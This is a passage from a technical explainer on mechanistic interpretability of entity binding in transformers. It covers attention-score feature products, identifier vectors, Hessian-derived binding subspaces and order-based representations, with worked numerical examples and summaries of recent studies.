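Added tags therefore work only while the features stay in separate vectors. If the network instead multiplies each object's features by a matrix, $T_1$ or $T_2$, the two sums differ by $(T_1 - T_2)(\phi_{\text{square}} - \phi_{\text{circle}})$, which is normally not zero. (Both results follow from adding up the vectors.)

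A transformer keeps a vector for every token, so it doesn't have to collect a whole scene in one vector. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 70B does so anyway, using texts that described seven boxes with up to three objects each and operations that changed their contents. Probes on the final token's residual stream did not recover the overall state of the boxes. A probe can miss information in a form it can't read, but the result suggests that the final token is a poor place to look for all the pairings of objects and boxes at once.

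### A score made of feature products

Attention can combine features on different tokens. Before the softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1, a head's score for a query token with activation $x$ and a key token with activation $x'$ is

$$x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x' = \sum_{i,j} z_i\, z'_j\; d_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, d_j$$

where $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are the strengths of the latents on the two tokens and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their decoder directions. This leaves out SAE error, biases and a constant scaling factor. The mixed derivative between a query latent and a key latent is the weight $d_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, d_j$, which is the same on every text. With 32 active latents on each token, a head's score for that pair of tokens is a sum of 1,024 such products.

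A bilinear MLP also has constant mixed derivatives, but it multiplies features of a single vector. In attention, one factor belongs to another token, so a Hessian restricted to one token's latents has no entry for the pair. The weights needn't be symmetric, so a head may attend from "then" to "If" but not the reverse.

Suppose a text says that Alice, a nurse, lives in Laos and Bob, a physicist, lives in Peru, and then asks where Bob lives. In this invented example, the final token has one feature for Bob's tag and another for "asks for a country". A matching tag adds 3 to a token's score, and being a country adds another 3. The table leaves out all other tokens.

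| key token | tag | score from tag | score from kind of answer | total score | attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | Alice's | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Laos | Alice's | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.045 |
| physicist | Bob's | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.045 |
| Peru | Bob's | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.907 |

No product in the score involves the name "Bob" or the country "Peru", so the same weights would work for any names and countries as long as the tags matched.

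### What softmax and normalisation add

The two matches add in the score, but softmax exponentiates each score, so they multiply in the attention weights. Removing either Bob's tag or "asks for a country" from the query lowers the attention on "Peru" to 0.476, and removing both lowers it to 0.25. The mixed difference of the two query features is therefore about 0.20 in the attention weight but exactly zero in the score.

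The head then multiplies this attention weight by the features it copies from "Peru", so the answer depends jointly on a tag at the query, a tag at the key and the copied features. An attribution graph with fixed attention would show only an edge from "Peru" with a weight of 0.907.

With softmax, the attention on each token also depends on the other tokens' scores. If another token's score rises, the attention on "Peru" falls, even if "Peru" and the query stay the same. A list of the products in one score leaves out this effect.

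Normalisation makes attention scores depend on unrelated features on the same token. A vector with nine perpendicular features of strength 1 has length 3, and seven more such features raise its length to 4. If the model divides the query by its length, all the scores in the table shrink by a quarter and the attention on "Peru" falls from 0.91 to 0.82. Rotary position encodings, which most recent language models use, rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so the weight between two features depends on the distance between their tokens.

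### Reading feature pairs from attention weights

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applies this expansion to a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers decomposed attention scores into products of SAE features, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. They also calculated how much each head contributes to an edge of an attribution graph, to identify which heads' scores to examine.

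One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two matches raise the attention score for the earlier "Sue". A "Mary" feature on the query interacts with a "token after Mary" feature on the key, and features for names of aunts and uncles interact on both the query and the key. The cross terms between the two matches are weak, as in the invented example above. For a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of the relevant heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts.

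In another prompt, the model is asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow. In some heads, the product of "yellow" on the query and "banana" on the key raises the attention score, while the product of "red" and "banana" lowers it. Other heads have the opposite signs. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". This is good evidence that the colour feature affects the answer through attention. But the test kept the banana fixed, so it covers only two of the four cases in a mixed difference. Repeating it with a red fruit would supply the other two.

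The method explains attention scores better than it explains where a head finally attends. Kamath and colleagues can list contributions for competing tokens, but they must search by hand for the ones that matter. Reconstruction errors also kept them from seeing some of the inputs to the features they traced.

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small and described the output features with rules based on pairs of input features. Each rule requires one feature on the current token and another on an earlier token. For example, one feature in the first layer activates on "then" when "If" came earlier. Around 100 rules were enough to describe a majority of features well, though later layers needed more rules and the fit was worse.

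These rules have the form of an AND, but the test doesn't show that both parts are necessary. Friedman and colleagues compared texts that strongly activated a feature with random texts that didn't activate it. Most random texts probably contain neither "If" nor "then" at the relevant places, so a rule that required only "then" might have scored almost as well. Texts with "then" but no earlier "If" would be a harder and more useful comparison.

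They also found features that depend on something being absent. One activates at the end of web addresses, but less strongly if "twitter" occurs in the text, because "twitter" draws attention away from the token that activates the feature. For other features in the first layer, they inserted such distracting words into texts and confirmed that the activation fell. The attention weight between the query and the distracting token is positive, so its sign doesn't show that the token suppresses the output. To see that, we also need to know what the head copies from the token.

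These distractors are common, though the paper's figures range from over a quarter of features to a majority of features with a rule of this kind, perhaps because the counting methods differ.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated the weights between SAE features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 without running the models on any text. They simulated a softmax over features and picked out query features with over 95% of their attention on ten keys. In real text, removing such a feature changed the relevant attention more than removing a comparable feature did, by a median factor of 43 to 2,161 depending on the layer and model. For features that attracted attention from many queries, the factor was 9 to 37.

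These are large effects, but Liu and Deng removed one feature at a time, so the results don't show which pairs of features act jointly. Their simulated softmax also makes all the features in a dictionary compete as if each were on its own token. In real text, the tokens compete, and the scores of a token's active features add up.

Two other methods work with low-dimensional subspaces of the activations. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify the low-dimensional signals that earlier components write and attention heads read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds subspaces in which matching queries and keys produce high scores, including subspaces for binding, and calculates how much of a score these subspaces leave unexplained. The second method is closer to binding than the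 banana example, where the preferred pairing is already stored in the weights.

### Identifiers shared by two tokens

The idea that language models tag entities comes largely from *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). Its main task used short texts that place two people in the capitals of different countries. For example, a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked which city Bob lives in. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each person and their country a shared identifier. When asked about a person, it finds the country whose identifier matches that person's and uses it to answer.

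To test this on LLaMA 30B, they replaced a country token's activations with those of a country token in the same place in another text. The model then assigned the new country to the person who had been linked to the original one. They also swapped the positions of the two people, or of the two countries, by altering the position encodings. This hardly changed the answers, so the link can't depend simply on where the tokens are.

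They then asked whether the identifiers are vectors that the model adds to a token's other features. They averaged the difference between the second and first country tokens' activations over many texts, then added this average to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. This should swap the identifiers without changing the countries. They did the same for people. The table gives the model's accuracy on the original text's questions, corrected for its general preference for some answers.

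| question about | no change | countries' identifiers exchanged | people's identifiers exchanged | both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Either exchange alone reverses the answers, and making both restores them. Adding random vectors instead leaves accuracy at 0.97 or above, so the reversal isn't just due to general damage.

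If each exchange is treated as a switch, these results also give a mixed difference, which for the first person is $0.97 - 0.00 - 0.00 + 0.99 = 1.96$. An AND of two switches has a mixed difference of 1, while a test of whether they agree has a mixed difference of 2. Accuracy therefore depends on whether the identifiers match, rather than on both being present. Each exchange has almost no effect on accuracy when averaged over the two settings of the other switch, so a sum of single effects would miss almost all of the mechanism.

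Feng and Steinhardt found identifiers in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the vectors also worked when transferred between tasks. On one question-answering task, however, they found a different mechanism instead, which they call direct binding.

The averaging would fail if the identifiers were random from one text to the next, so an SAE could have latents for "first entity" and "second entity". This eases the earlier worry that identifiers might leave an SAE nothing to label, but it does not show that existing SAEs contain such latents. Feng and Steinhardt also found that combinations of identifier vectors work as identifiers, so a few separate latents may describe them poorly.

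### A Hessian that finds the binding subspace

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) uses second derivatives to find the directions that store identifiers. It studies Tulu 2 13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 with 5,120-dimensional activations.

In texts with two people, they moved the identifiers to the midpoint between them, so that neither attribute matched one person better than the other. They then moved the people's activations apart by a small vector $x$ and the attributes' activations apart by a small vector $y$. If $F(x,y)$ measures how strongly the model links the first person to the first attribute, the matrix of interest is

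$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y)$$

Each entry of $H$ measures how one direction on the people's tokens interacts with one on the attributes' tokens. Singular value decomposition finds the pairs of directions that interact most strongly. The method uses the same $x$ and $y$ in every layer to keep the calculation manageable.

A simplified model shows why the midpoint is a good place to take derivatives. Let $x$ and $y$ be single numbers, and let the strength of the link be the sigmoid of $6xy$. At the midpoint, $x$ and $y$ are both 0. Changing either one alone has no effect there, so both first derivatives are zero, but the mixed derivative is 1.5. When $x$ and $y$ are both 1 and the link is almost certain, the mixed derivative is −0.07. A Hessian at a confidently answered question could therefore miss the interaction or give it the wrong sign, as in the earlier examples of ANDs far above their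 thresholds. (These values follow from the formula for the sigmoid.)

To test whether the model uses these directions, Feng and colleagues swapped them between entities in texts with three names. The top 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap the pairings, even for the third name, which was not in the texts they used to calculate the Hessian. A subspace found by gradient descent on two-name texts could swap the pairings of the first two names but not those of the second and third.

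They also used the subspace to read statements out of the model's activations. Separate probes detected names, countries, occupations and foods, and they matched each attribute to a name by similarity within the subspace. Each text contained six facts about two people. The table gives the share of texts with all six facts right and the Jaccard index, which is the number of correct statements divided by the number of distinct statements in the prediction and the true answer combined.

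| subspace | template texts, all correct | template texts, Jaccard | short stories, all correct | short stories, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 97% | 0.99 | 55% | 0.90 |
| gradient descent, 50 dimensions | 0% | 0.35 | 1% | 0.39 |
| random, 50 dimensions | 0% | 0.33 | 0% | 0.32 |

A method that finds all six attributes but assigns only three to the right person has a Jaccard index of $3/9 = 0.33$. The random subspace scores almost exactly this on the template texts, where the individual probes are at least 99% accurate. The probes find the attributes, but without a good measure of binding the method can't match them to the right people.

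The Hessian works less well when there are more entities. In a three-person text, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second and third people, even though exchanging their directions worked. Feng and colleagues suspect that the 50-dimensional subspace contains some directions unrelated to binding, or leaves out part of the binding information. The subspace also partly reflects the order of the tokens. Because $F$ depends on everything the model does before it answers, $H$ doesn't show which heads or MLPs are responsible.

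### Order, cells and pointers

Later results suggest that order is a large part of what identifiers represent. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which each entity has several relations, such as the city a person comes from and the city they live in. They numbered entities and relations by order of appearance. Regression on the middle-layer activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B predicted both numbers almost perfectly using two to five dimensions. The answer tokens form a rough grid when plotted in two of these dimensions, with one direction for the entity and another for the relation.

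To test whether the models use this grid, the researchers moved an answer token's activation to different points on it. The logit for that answer was highest in the cell that matched its entity and relation, and fell as the activation moved away. Other questions gave an example of the relation, such as one person's name and current city, and then asked for another person's city. Shifting the example's relation number made the original answer less likely and the answer for the next relation more likely. Disturbing these dimensions reduced accuracy far more than disturbing random ones.

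Dai and colleagues propose that the model gets the entity number from the name in the question and the relation number from the example, then retrieves the answer in the matching cell. This resembles the invented example with Bob and Peru, where attention combines a match on the person with a match on the kind of answer. Their experiments don't show that the combination happens inside a single head.

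An order number raises a difficulty for attention that separate tags don't. If the query has the number $q$ and a key has the number $k$, their product $qk$ is largest for the last entity, whatever the query asks for. A score of $qk - k^2/2$ solves this. For $q = 2$ it is 1.5, 2 and 1.5 for the first three entities, so the second one wins. The mixed derivative is 1 for every pair of numbers, including those that don't match. The term that makes the right entity win is $-k^2/2$, which depends on the key alone. A researcher who kept only the interactions would therefore lose the part that selects the answer. (This is algebra, and the models may solve the problem in another way.)

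The $k^2$ term requires the keys to lie on a curve instead of a straight line. *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a blog post by jackransome about order identifiers in Qwen3-14B, gives informal evidence for curved representations. It reports curves whose shape changes with the number of people in the text, and intervening on these curves affected the model's answers. Ordinary probes had found another neat curve, but it had no causal role.

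That post follows up on Prakash and colleagues (2025), who call this kind of retrieval a lookback. The model places one copy of an identifier, the address, with the information it will need, and another copy, the pointer, on a later token. Attention compares the two and copies the information from the matching address. We could therefore use derivatives to study two steps of a lookback: copying the identifier, which can be linear once the attention pattern is fixed, and matching the copies, which is a product.

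*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) found that retrieval by position works for short lists but becomes noisy for entities in the middle as the list grows. The models then also rely on a lexical mechanism, which uses the other word in the pair, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the answer. If a text says that Ann loves pie and the question is who loves pie, the lexical mechanism finds "Ann" through "pie". Much of the evidence for identifiers comes from texts with only two or three entities, where these other mechanisms may matter less.

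### What each scheme would leave in the derivatives

The table compares the derivatives that ideal versions of these schemes would produce. Its entries follow from the definitions, and the studies above don't report them in this form.

| scheme | within one token | between a query and a key |
|---|---|---|
| conjunctive feature | "red" and "square" have a positive mixed difference in the MLP's output | none required |
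| added identifier | none between the identifier and the word, because the model only adds them | large weight for matching identifiers, whatever the words |
| order number | possibly a curved function of the number | the same product for every pair of numbers, plus a term from the key alone |
| lexical | none required | large weight between "pie" on the query and a copy of "pie" on the token "Ann" |
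| reflexive | none required | large weight between a pointer to "Ann" on the query and "Ann" on the key |

Only the conjunctive feature would necessarily appear in the derivatives across a single MLP. If a model uses added identifiers, a JSAE could produce an accurate, sparse graph of every MLP without any edge that explains how the model pairs people with countries. The graphs might show how an MLP computes an identifier, but not how the model compares two identifiers.

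The schemes can also coexist, so finding one of these signatures doesn't rule out the others. For example, a model might use a conjunctive feature for a common phrase such as "red square" and identifiers for people newly introduced in a text.

### Stored pairs and arbitrary pairs

A model can learn combinations such as "not good" and "yellow banana" in training. The sentiment-negation circuit in the bilinear model has weights for combining negation with sentiment, and some of Claude's attention heads have weights that favour "yellow" with "banana". Both are real interactions that depend on what the two features mean. A model can't learn the pairing in "Bob lives in Peru" in advance in the same way, because another text may put Bob in Laos. With identifiers, a model doesn't need a separate weight for every pair, because the same few directions work for every name and country.

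We can tell a stored interaction from binding by changing the pairing while keeping the words. For example, we could write that the banana is red and the fire engine is yellow, then ask for the colour of the banana. A stored interaction would favour "yellow" however the text pairs the colours, whereas binding should favour the colour the text gives the banana. An interaction that contributes to binding should also keep its strength when other words replace "banana" and "red".

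The published JSAE experiments don't include a test of this kind. Of these methods, Feng and colleagues' is the closest to computing a feature-level Hessian on a binding task, but the entries of their matrix refer to directions in the residual stream, not SAE latents. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* studies binding within attention but also uses subspaces rather than SAE latents. Kamath and colleagues use SAE features and list entity binding among the applications they hope to study.

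A feature-level version could begin with the same two-person texts. Researchers would look for latents that distinguish the first person from the second whatever their names, and for matching latents on the countries. They would then swap these latents between the people, between the countries, and between both pairs at once, and check whether the answers follow the pattern that Feng and Steinhardt found. If the swaps had no effect, the identifiers might be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Swapping the reconstruction errors would test this. Identifiers missing from the dictionary would also show up in the attention scores as a large product between the errors on the two tokens.
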